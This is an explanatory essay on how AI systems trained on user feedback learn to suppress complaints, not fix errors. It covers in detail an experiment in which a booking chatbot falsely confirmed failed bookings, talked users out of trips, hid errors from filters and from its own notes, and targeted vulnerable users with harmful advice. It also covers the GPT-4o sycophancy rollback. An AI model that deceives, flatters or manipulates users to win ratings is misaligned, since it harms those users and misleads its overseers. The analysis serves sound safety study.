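# When AI systems learn to reduce complaints instead of errors

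## What complaints measure and why they are used as feedback

People object to what AI systems do when, for example, a user clicks the thumbs-down under a chatbot's wrong answer, a customer writes in about a booking that never went through, or a patient appeals a refusal that software helped to produce. Developers and institutions collect these objections, train AI systems on them and use them to judge how well the systems work. In both cases, they assume that fewer objections mean fewer errors. This assumption fails in cases of complaint suppression, where complaints or appeals fall without a matching fall in errors.

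A training process can suppress complaints without anyone intending it or knowing, unlike an institution that buries its appeal form on purpose. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to go along with fewer objections, and people stay quiet for many reasons besides having received a correct answer.

### Contestation, complaint and appeal

Contestation is any act by which a person challenges an AI system's output or decision, from a thumbs-down to a formal appeal. A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction that asks for a response but need not reopen a decision. An appeal is a formal request to review a decision and possibly reverse it. A lexicon hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction, using definitions from international standards. It defines *Complaint* as an "expression of dissatisfaction, other than appeal" to which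 the sender expects a response, and *Appeal* as a request that an inspection body reconsider a decision it has made. A broader entry, taken from a 2019 standard, also covers complaints about the complaints-handling process itself, so a person who cannot find the appeal form can complain about that regardless of whether the decision was right. A thumbs-down is contestation but hardly a complaint in the strict sense, because the person who clicks it usually expects no reply.

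Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that automate decisions about people to safeguard at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and "to contest the decision". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contestation, which concerns the decision already made, from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as telling a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with an income $5,000 higher. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that recourse assumes the decision was valid, whereas contestation starts from the presumption that it may have been wrong. This makes contestation the more relevant of the two for finding errors.

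Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong, using the example of a bank that means to lend to everyone who will repay. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her data, accurately recorded and properly weighed, put her chance of repaying above the bank's threshold. Even with perfect data and the best possible model, the bank would refuse some people who would have repaid, because no prediction is certain, and those people could not easily prove that they would have. The error rate in the arithmetic below counts every decision that doesn't match the facts, including those that are very hard to contest.

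### Why developers want objections

Objections cost a company little to collect. To have answers checked, it must hire people and guess which answers to show them, whereas users object without pay as they use the system. Objections also come from the people affected, who often know things the developer does not, such as whether the income on a form is right. NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance that accompanies the institute's AI risk management framework (now under revision), recommends building problem reports and appeals into the metrics for evaluating AI systems because many outcomes may not be visible to the people who develop and deploy them. NIST suggests tracking the rate of appeals and their results, and measuring how many people take part in feedback and how many know that they can.

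A complaint is also about a particular output, such as one booking, so it shows a developer where to look, whereas an average test score shows only that something is wrong. Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* lists possible improvement for all users among the benefits of such feedback. Some governments now expect feedback to lead to improvements. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026) asks the owner of an AI tool to be able to say that a human will see each flag and that "repeated issues will change the system".

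*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much a user's objection helps a model correct an answer. The researchers took 500 hard user questions with answers from a strong model and had another model write four versions of each answer, each with a different fault. The faults were an inverted cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a wrong name and a reversed logical condition. A large and a small model then tried to improve each faulty answer, with and without a simulated user's objection. The large model, which had also planted the faults, repaired 86.3% of them without the objection and 95.6% with it. The small model repaired 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. On 1,000 real conversations, the large model went from 70% to 89% and the small one from 26% to 53%, but these figures are rougher because the researchers'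 hand-checks agreed poorly with the automatic scoring.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested an AI judge, the obvious substitute for users. They selected the real conversations in which only the answer written with the user's objection had solved the problem. The judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. So users catch some errors that AI judges miss, and a developer who stops using user objections will miss those errors too.

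It is less clear whether objections make good training material in bulk. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them "noisy as a learning signal" in its subtitle. Even in the study with more encouraging results, a model classified only 47.9% of the objections in real conversations as containing feedback that applies to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found an error in the recipe.

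Complaints are also rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. An automatic analysis of what they typed found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, so developers who showed annoyance in their next message mostly did not press a button.

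### From a score to a behaviour

A reward signal is the score that training pushes an AI system to increase. In reinforcement learning, the system tries many behaviours, a scoring rule assigns a number to each, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent and low-scoring behaviour rarer. The algorithm uses only the score. Suppose a customer service conversation loses a point whenever the customer complains. A conversation in which the customer doesn't complain because she got her refund then scores the same as one in which she doesn't complain because she never found out that the refund had failed, and training strengthens the system's behaviour in both.

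Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on people's judgements. In its usual form, paid raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Because people cannot rate all the answers that training generates, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Training therefore rewards what looks good to a rater, which is close to what is good but not the same. Developers can also use user feedback, the ratings of people using the product. Users have a stake in the answer that paid raters lack, but they also talk with the system at length before rating it, which gives the system more chance to influence the rating. One possible result is sycophancy, telling people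 what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once it is used for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being reliable when people start aiming at it, is a later reformulation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and the causal one matters most for complaints. A measure is often an effect of the thing it stands for, as when pupils' grades rise because they have learned more. A teacher who alters the grades changes the measure without changing the learning. Errors lead to complaints only if a person notices the error and then decides to object, so someone can reduce complaints by interfering with either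 step, without tampering with the complaints themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a variety of the causal mechanism, in which fixing a variable on the path from goal to measure stops the measure from depending on the goal.

The effect of Goodhart's law can be mild or severe. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and calculate how the goal changes on average as one selects for higher values of M. If G and ξ follow independent bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising. With a variance of 4 for G and 1 for ξ, G makes up about four fifths of an extreme value of M. But they also construct a case in which the discrepancy occasionally takes enormous values, mostly when the goal is low, and selecting for M then drives the goal to its minimum.

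For complaints, M would be the absence of complaints, G the absence of errors, and ξ everything else that keeps people quiet. How large ξ can grow depends on the system and its users, and no theorem determines it. A system that talks to the people who might complain can influence ξ much more than one that sorts parcels. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the strong form of the law may apply to essentially any algorithm that operates in and modifies a complex environment.

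### How errors become complaints

The number of justified complaints, meaning complaints about decisions that really were wrong, is a product of four quantities:

justified complaints = decisions × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors objected to

Sociologists of law described the last two steps before anyone applied them to AI. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner and colleagues (1981) identified three stages, which they called naming (recognising an injury), blaming (holding somebody responsible for it) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). The formula combines blaming and claiming in its last factor. They held that disputes, inside and outside the courts, account for "a tiny fraction" of the events that could have become disputes, and they warned in a note that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be manipulated. Kritzer, who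 studies how lawsuits develop, describes the path as a series of barriers, the first of which is recognising the injury.

Take 100,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong. The people affected notice 40% of the errors and object to 25% of those they notice. That makes 5,000 wrong decisions, 2,000 noticed errors and 500 justified complaints. Suppose that the institution upholds every one of them. It then corrects 500 errors, and 4,500 remain. Now halve each of the three rates in turn:

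| | Wrong decisions | Errors noticed | Justified complaints | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Error rate halved to 2.5% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,250 |
| Share noticed halved to 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 4,750 |
| Share objected to halved to 12.5% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 4,750 |

All three changes cut complaints to 250, but only a lower error rate reduces the number of wrong decisions. The other two leave people slightly worse off than before, because 250 errors that people would have reported and the institution would have fixed now go uncorrected. Complaints can even hold steady while things get much worse. If the error rate doubles to 10% and the share noticed halves to 20%, there are still 500 complaints, but 9,500 errors go uncorrected.

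The share of errors that people notice and the share of noticed errors that they object to are both easily reduced. Developers are responsible for showing that a model is reliable overall, but, as Huang and Grote stress, the person affected by a decision has to find the error in her own case. The explanations that institutions usually offer ("with an income $5,000 higher you would have got the loan") do little to help her find mistakes in the underlying data. Objecting requires a channel that people can find and use. An expert quoted in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, said that where non-judicial channels are hidden or missing, "you cannot even exercise" the right to contest properly without assistance.

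The shares also differ between groups, which the totals don't show. Suppose the 100,000 decisions are split equally between two groups with the same 5% error rate, and each group notices 40% of the errors. If one group objects to 40% of the errors it notices and the other to 10%, the first produces 400 complaints and the second 100. An institution guided by complaint numbers will focus on the first group, though both suffer errors equally often. Felstiner and colleagues pointed to a similar pattern among consumers, where better-off buyers expressed more dissatisfaction with their purchases, perhaps because they expected more and not because they had bought worse goods.

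### The reversal rate

The reversal rate, the share of reviewed appeals in which the original decision is overturned, can also fail to reveal suppression. It is often cited in arguments over health insurers' denials. Its weakness becomes clear once unfounded complaints, which every real system receives, are taken into account. Nam and colleagues note that a correct answer may frustrate a user who does not understand it. *Two Means to an End Goal* reports excessive contestation and attempts to game public systems, and traces both to people's wish for some control over the outcome.

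Suppose 190 unfounded complaints arrive along with the 500 justified ones, every complaint asks for a review, and the reviewers get every case right. They overturn 500 of 690 decisions, a reversal rate of 72%. If something deters half of the justified complainants and none of the others, the rate falls to 250 of 440, or 57%, and the original decisions look better even though they haven't changed. If something deters half of both groups, the rate is 250 of 345, which is still 72%, so nobody could detect the drop in complaints from the rate alone.

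A real improvement produces the same figures. If the error rate halves and unfounded complaints stay at 190, the institution again sees 440 complaints and a reversal rate of 57%. It therefore cannot tell from complaint numbers and reversal rates whether the system makes half as many mistakes or its victims are half as likely to notice them. To find out, it needs evidence from outside the complaints, such as a random audit, which independently checks a random sample of decisions whether or not anyone complained.

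### When suppression is cheaper than correction

Because the formula is a product, halving any one factor has the same effect on complaints. Let k_e be the effort needed to halve the error rate, k_n the effort needed to halve the share of errors noticed, and k_o the effort needed to halve the share objected to. A system under pressure only to reduce complaints will work on the error rate only if k_e is the smallest of the three. Otherwise, it can be expected to suppress complaints by making users less likely to notice errors or object to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar rule from experiments with AI systems that improve themselves under an AI judge. Under enough pressure, a system tends to satisfy a reward signal that is learnable and "cheaper to satisfy than the true objective" instead of that objective.

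For an institution, correcting errors takes money and staff time and can harm its reputation. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists institutional cost-benefit calculations among the factors that decide how challenges to AI systems turn out, and Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions. If an error saves the institution money, as a wrongly refused payment does, correcting it also means making the payment. For a model in training, the obstacle is closer to difficulty, which depends on how far its behaviour has to change and how often it already produces the better behaviour by chance. A polite sentence is easy to produce, but a correct diagnosis of an obscure software fault may be beyond the model. In that case, more training pressure won't produce the diagnosis, and the model can raise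 its score only by suppressing complaints.

The condition can also favor fixing errors. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, correcting the database is easier than keeping customers from noticing that the business is closed when they arrive. But k_e probably rises over time, since developers tend to fix the easy errors first, so a system that at first learns from complaints may later suppress them. What the developer does with an objection also matters a great deal. In the experiments of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the model received the objection as information about what was wrong, and it repaired more faults. When training only pushes down a count of objections, the system doesn't get that information and has to find its own way to lower the count.

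Five ways of lowering the complaint rate recur in real systems, including hiding, persuading and pleasing. Hiding keeps errors out of sight, so people notice a smaller share of them. Persuading lowers the same share by convincing people that a wrong answer is right, and they may miss the fault even when they examine the answer closely. Pleasing mainly makes people less willing to object, through agreement, flattery or warmth. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) mentions an early version of this worry, in which an algorithm learns to give explanations that people find appealing instead of accurate ones. Persuading and pleasing are both forms of feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by influencing the rater rather than by doing the task well.

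Compensating settles a complaint with a refund, a credit or an apology. It is the hardest of the five to judge, because the customer may get everything she was owed. But a refund issued before anyone has found out what went wrong leaves the cause in place for the next customer, even though the record shows that the first was satisfied.

Deterring makes objecting slower, harder or more frightening. Of these methods, it is the one designers most often defend openly, since reviewers have limited time and some appeals are hopeless or abusive. *AppealMod* (2023), a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit, made appealing take more effort in the hope that moderators would have fewer appeals to read but grant just as many. In the example above, extra effort that removed half of the unfounded complaints and none of the justified ones would raise the reversal rate from 72% to 84% and leave every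 correction in place. That outcome depends on people with good cases being more willing to make the effort than people with bad ones.

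## A booking chatbot that learned to hide failed bookings

Hiding errors is the easiest form of complaint suppression to study in isolation, because researchers can build a setting in which the system cannot fix the error and the user cannot see it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this by asking a chatbot to book flights, hotels, restaurant tables and event tickets through a software tool that always returned an error. They trained the chatbot on ratings from simulated users, who could read its messages but not the tool's. Before training, the chatbot told users that something had gone wrong. During training, it learned to hide the failure, often by claiming to have made the booking.

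Booking was one of four settings. In the other three, users of a therapy app wanted approval for a harmful habit, people asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and people asked political questions that revealed their own views. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations, 12,800 of them for booking. The chatbot in the main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It behaved almost entirely well at first, apart from some of its risky advice.

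### The training loop

The training loop imitates a company that keeps retraining its product on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. At the start of each round, the current version of the chatbot continues a batch of conversations from openings it has not seen before. In the booking setting, the opening already contains the user's request and details, the call to the booking tool and the tool's error message, and the chatbot writes the next message to the user.

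A second language model then plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers average the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the second model gives it, so an even split between 6 and 7 produces a score of 6.5. If the chatbot replied more than once, they average the scores of its replies. They label the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and drop the rest. They use this method because the simulated users were bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. One conversation in eight gets a label, which is more than in real products. The Google developers in the previous section rated 2% of theirs.

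The researchers train the chatbot on the labelled conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). RLHF usually relies on comparisons between answers, but these users rate only one answer at a time, which is enough for KTO. It makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more probable and replies like the thumbs-down ones less probable. The updated chatbot then holds the next batch of conversations. The researchers repeat this until the ratings stop rising and keep the version with the highest ratings, as a developer probably would.

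Such a loop can quickly amplify a rare behaviour. Suppose the chatbot happens to avoid mentioning a failed booking in 8 of 160 conversations (5%), and users rate those 8 highest. If the thumbs-up group contains ten conversations, those 8 make up 80% of the examples the chatbot learns to imitate. Concealment is then more common in the next round, and random variation is more likely to produce bolder versions of it, such as claiming outright that the booking succeeded.

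This loop finds new behaviour only through random variation, and the chatbot's safety training pushed against the highest-rated replies, so the researchers had not assumed it would learn anything harmful. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. An earlier version of the experiment, which used a different algorithm and trained only on the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably. The researchers conclude that the ratings are at fault and that a stronger training method would make the manipulation more effective.

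### Three ways to avoid admitting a failure

The simulated user tended to give the chatbot a bad rating when it mentioned the error. No reply could make the tool work, so the effort needed to reduce the error rate (k_e in the previous section) was effectively infinite.

The chatbot learned to claim success when its tools failed. In one conversation published by Williams and colleagues, a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival, but the tool returned an error. The original chatbot reported a technical problem and promised to try again. The trained one said it had found the information, quoted a pass for 23 to 25 June at $50, and offered to book it. In another conversation, the trained chatbot confirmed a table for two at a rooftop restaurant whose reservation system was down.

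Besides giving false confirmations, which kept users from noticing the failure, the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. A user who gives up the trip no longer wants the booking, so she has nothing to complain about. At other times, the chatbot acted as if it had never called the tool and asked for more details, which postponed the bad news until after the rating. Ratings rose even though the tool failed every time, before and after training, and the chatbot made no additional bookings.

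The researchers' instructions to the models made this outcome more likely. They told the model playing the user that "The user doesn't like errors." They told the chatbot that its primary goal was a great user experience, and that users would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one. Ordinary product instructions would rarely state so openly that errors could be hidden. But the chatbot's instructions also forbade it to give ticket details without a successful tool call, and its false confirmations broke that rule. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can override an explicit rule against false information, but not how often a chatbot would learn to hide errors without the hint.

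Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming. Earlier researchers had used the term "feedback tampering" for manipulating users into giving good ratings that don't reflect their interests. Williams and colleagues avoid that term because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, such as a change in her values. The booking chatbot's customer has the same standards as before, but she has been wrongly told that she has a table. In a talk titled *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll said that a system trained on human feedback has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary", including tricking the user where that works.

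### Raters who see only part of what happened

The user in the booking setting can reward a false confirmation without being careless or gullible. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which Williams and colleagues cite, Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of raters in her position. It separates the full history of what a system did, s, from what the rater observes, o. Several histories can produce the same observation, so the theory includes a belief function, B(s | o), the probability that the rater gives to each history after seeing o. In the example below, Lang and colleagues assume that she considers only histories that would have produced what she saw.

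In their example, a software agent installs programs while a person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the first installation succeeds and the second fails with its errors discarded, the log shows nothing after the first success. The theory calls the probability that the person then suspects a hidden error p_H. It uses a separate probability for a completely empty log, because she may expect the agent to behave differently in that case.

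The same reasoning applies to bookings. Let the user's rating be +1 for a booking that she knows is real and −1 for one that she knows has failed. When the chatbot tells her that it has booked the table, she can't check, and she thinks there is a probability p that the claim is false. Her rating is then the average over the two possibilities:

rating of a confirmation = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

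If p is 10%, a false confirmation earns 0.8 and an admission of failure earns −1. The false confirmation earns more whenever p is below 100%. A true confirmation also earns 0.8, because the user sees the same words, so training on her ratings doesn't favor true confirmations over false ones.

Users who value honesty can change the result, but they may have to value it highly. If the user gives an admitted failure a rating of a instead of −1, admitting the failure earns a higher average rating than hiding it only when a is greater than 1 − 2p. With p at 10%, she would have to rate an honest apology almost as highly as a successful booking. With a more suspicious user, for whom p is 50%, any rating above zero is enough, but she also gives lower ratings to chatbots that truthfully report a booking. Better information would solve the problem more directly. For example, she could rate the chatbot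 after arriving at the restaurant, as in proposals for delayed ratings.

### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

None of the booking chatbot's users can see the tool's error. Users in the therapy setting differ in what they reward, and Williams and colleagues used that setting to test whether training could produce a chatbot that misbehaves only with some of them.

The researchers divided the simulated users into two types. They instructed the model that rated replies to favour approval of a harmful habit, such as overspending, when it rated for "gameable" users, and to favour being told to stop when it rated for the others. The chatbot could not see these instructions, but it received notes on each user, as a product with a memory feature would. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The researchers then reduced the gameable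 share to 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

The researchers compared replies to two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants help to stop. Both had the same history and wrote the same message. Only the character traits in the notes differed, with one Mateo described as independent and the other as gullible. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more.

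This barely shows in an average. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are with gameable users, and all 20 go badly. The overall rate of harm is 2%, and satisfaction goes up because those 20 people liked their replies and nobody else noticed a change. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of finding no bad ones. A test that leaves out the notes on users may find none, however many questions it includes.

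*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a LessWrong post, explains why such a small share is enough. It argues that the number of examples from gameable users probably matters, not their share of the total, just as a model can learn about Paris from a small part of its training text. The amount of harm that these users received hardly depended on how many of them there were. If that holds in deployed products, a company with more users has more to worry about, since 2% of a large user base supplies many examples.

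The result depends on whether the chatbot can tell users apart. Suppose a share f of users are gameable, and a harmful reply gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses b points with anyone else. A chatbot that can identify gameable users gains rating points by harming them, however small f is. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gains only if f × g is greater than (1 − f) × b. If 2% of users are gameable, g would have to be more than 49 times b, so other users' bad ratings would protect the gameable ones.

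The chatbot easily learned to tell users apart. In follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, the researchers removed the word "gullible" and its equivalents from the notes. In one version, gameable users had traits such as a lucky red armband and the others had traits such as a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster than with the original notes, possibly because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. Other versions had no notes. When users' opening messages differed only subtly, or not at all, the chatbot had to work out the type from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded the behaviour.

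Training on feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it cannot pick out the most vulnerable ones.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add examples of safe behaviour to every round of training, taken from two public collections that people had labelled for harmlessness. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others. The chatbot could learn to answer questions from those collections safely while still learning to give the simulated users harmful replies, because the ratings still rewarded those replies.

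The second remedy was to filter the conversations before each update. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, removed the harmful ones to keep any thumbs-up for a bad reply out of the training data. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything scoring above 2 removed. They also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and some of their advantages disappeared when the researchers combined them.

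Filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead. When a user asked about the film festival, the filtered version agreed that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring, and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer before paying for a whole weekend. The reply contains no false statement about the booking and sounds like considerate advice. The filter blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, but honest replies were still rated badly, so the chatbot learned another way to avoid one.

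The researchers had expected the filter to work here, because it had access to the tool's error messages and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. But conversations in which the chatbot steered users away from booking often passed. GPT-4o-mini also measured the results of the experiment, and in that role it detected the steering because it was told to check specifically how far the chatbot had tried to dissuade the user from booking. The filter was told to look for harm in general, which is all a developer can tell it to do before knowing which trick the chatbot will learn.

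Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political settings. GPT-4o-mini recognised harmful conversations well and removed most of them, but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers think the chatbot learned this from the borderline conversations that remained. If users consistently rate a slightly irresponsible reply above a responsible one, the chatbot may become more irresponsible than any example in its training data. To prevent that, a developer would need ratings that never favour the slightly worse reply, which is much harder than removing the worst conversations.

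Reading the chatbot's reasoning sometimes revealed the concealment. The researchers let it write private notes, called a scratchpad, before each reply. When a flight search for a trip to Bali failed, the notes of the chatbot trained without a filter included a plan to reply "without mentioning the error", which anyone checking them could have caught. With the scratchpad, this chatbot usually stopped inventing booking details, but it still didn't mention the error. The notes of the chatbot trained with a filter discussed the user's worry about monkeys at the temples and suggested other dates or destinations, but never mentioned the error. These are single examples, but if they are typical, the filter made the concealment harder to find in the notes as well as in the replies.

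In the therapy setting, the chatbot's scratchpad reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is short for reinforcement learning). They had never trained the chatbot with a scratchpad, so the distortion must have spread from its replies to its reasoning. According to the notes on the user in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The chatbot advised him against taking it in only one of 20 attempts.

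### What the standard tests measured

A developer would normally run safety tests before releasing the trained chatbot. The researchers ran three public ones. The first asks quiz questions with and without a hint of what the user believes, and measures how much the hint changes the accuracy of the answers. The second asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and checks whether the comments become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third gives the model the start of a sentence and measures how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. The conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), prints the scores, where higher means worse:

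| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

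The booking chatbot gets exactly the same scores as the untrained model. This makes sense because none of the tests includes a tool that fails out of the user's sight. A person trying to book a restaurant also hasn't expressed an opinion for a sycophantic model to agree with.

The therapy chatbot trained with safety data is a worse case for a developer because it still encouraged harmful habits despite scoring better than the untrained model on every test. Safety data of this kind is a standard part of training, so a company could add it in good faith, see the scores improve and conclude that the problem was gone.

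The bad behaviour carried over to variations of the same setting that the chatbot had not met in training, and sometimes to different settings. The chatbot trained to give risky advice, for example, also lied consistently about bookings. A test that resembled the training conversations more closely would therefore have had a good chance of finding the behaviour. In replies to readers of their LessWrong post, the researchers guessed that models would score much worse on the public tests if every question came with the notes on a gameable user. They expected such checks to catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all. An outside evaluator is unlikely to have such notes or the training conversations, so only the company that trained the model can run the most useful version of the test.

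### How far the result carries

No real person took part in the experiment. The researchers give cost and ethics as reasons, since a test with real users would have meant deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use and repeatedly retraining it on what people clicked. They point to similar effects in a separate experiment, which used paid raters and lower-stakes tasks. Companies have also trained commercial products on ratings from real users, but nobody controlled what those users could see or what they rewarded.

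The simulated users were also gameable by design, because their instructions determined what they liked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a small minority of such users is enough for the effect to appear. This is convincing for the therapy setting, where they tested a minority of 2% and it is easy to believe that some people want approval for a bad habit. It is weaker for risky advice, where the simulated user always enjoyed the harmful choice. In reality, someone who skips a transplant drug may feel fine that day and lose the organ later. The researchers call this part of the set-up somewhat unrealistic, and say the effect in practice would depend on how well a model could predict who will have a good experience.

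A booking tool that fails every time is also unrealistic, but a tool that usually works might reward concealment more. If 98 bookings in 100 succeed, customers have little reason to doubt a confirmation, so p in the calculation above is small and a false confirmation gets nearly the full rating. The chatbot would still see an error message when a booking failed, which is a clearer cue than a red armband. But with a tool that usually works, the chatbot could often get good ratings honestly, and it would have fewer chances to learn concealment during training. Williams and colleagues didn't run this version, which would be the most informative one for a company with a real booking service.

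The models were small. The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased sharply at every size, although they had adjusted the training less carefully than for Llama. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The experiments do not show what happens in much larger models, which may have more robust safety training but may also be better at working out what kind of person they are talking to. The conversations were also short, with one or two chatbot replies. In trials with up to ten replies, training became too unstable to produce more harm than in the short conversations.

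The biggest difference between the simulated customers and real ones is timing. A simulated customer rates the chatbot within the conversation and never tries to use the booking. A real customer who was falsely told she had a reservation finds out when she arrives at the restaurant, and the company hears about it, even if her earlier thumbs-up stays in the training data. The researchers expect that users would eventually discover lies about bookings. But the customer whom the filtered chatbot talked out of the film festival stays home, believing she decided against it because of the subtitles, and never learns that the booking system was down.

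## Two products trained on user reactions

Two companies have described the results of training commercial products on the reactions of real users, rather than the simulated users that the booking chatbot learned from. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days after release. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI programmer, reported that its model had learned to avoid bad ratings by not doing the work.

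### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI often updates the model in ChatGPT without changing its name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account of the incident, describes the process. Engineers test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones and train the model again. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The April update added the signal from the thumbs buttons, brought in fresher data and changed how the model uses memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations.

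The new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares their reactions. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users preferred its replies to those of the other candidate versions and were more likely to return to it daily.

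Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try each model by hand, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against users' approval and launched the model.

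The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

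### How a new reward weakens an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen without any change to the primary signal itself. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. In this illustration, with invented numbers, the developer adds the users' rating to the primary score with a weight of 0.8:

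| Reply | Primary score | Users' rating | Total (primary + 0.8 × rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 11.2 |
| Flattering | 5 | 7 | 10.6 |
| Flattering, with memory of the user | 5 | 9 | 12.2 |

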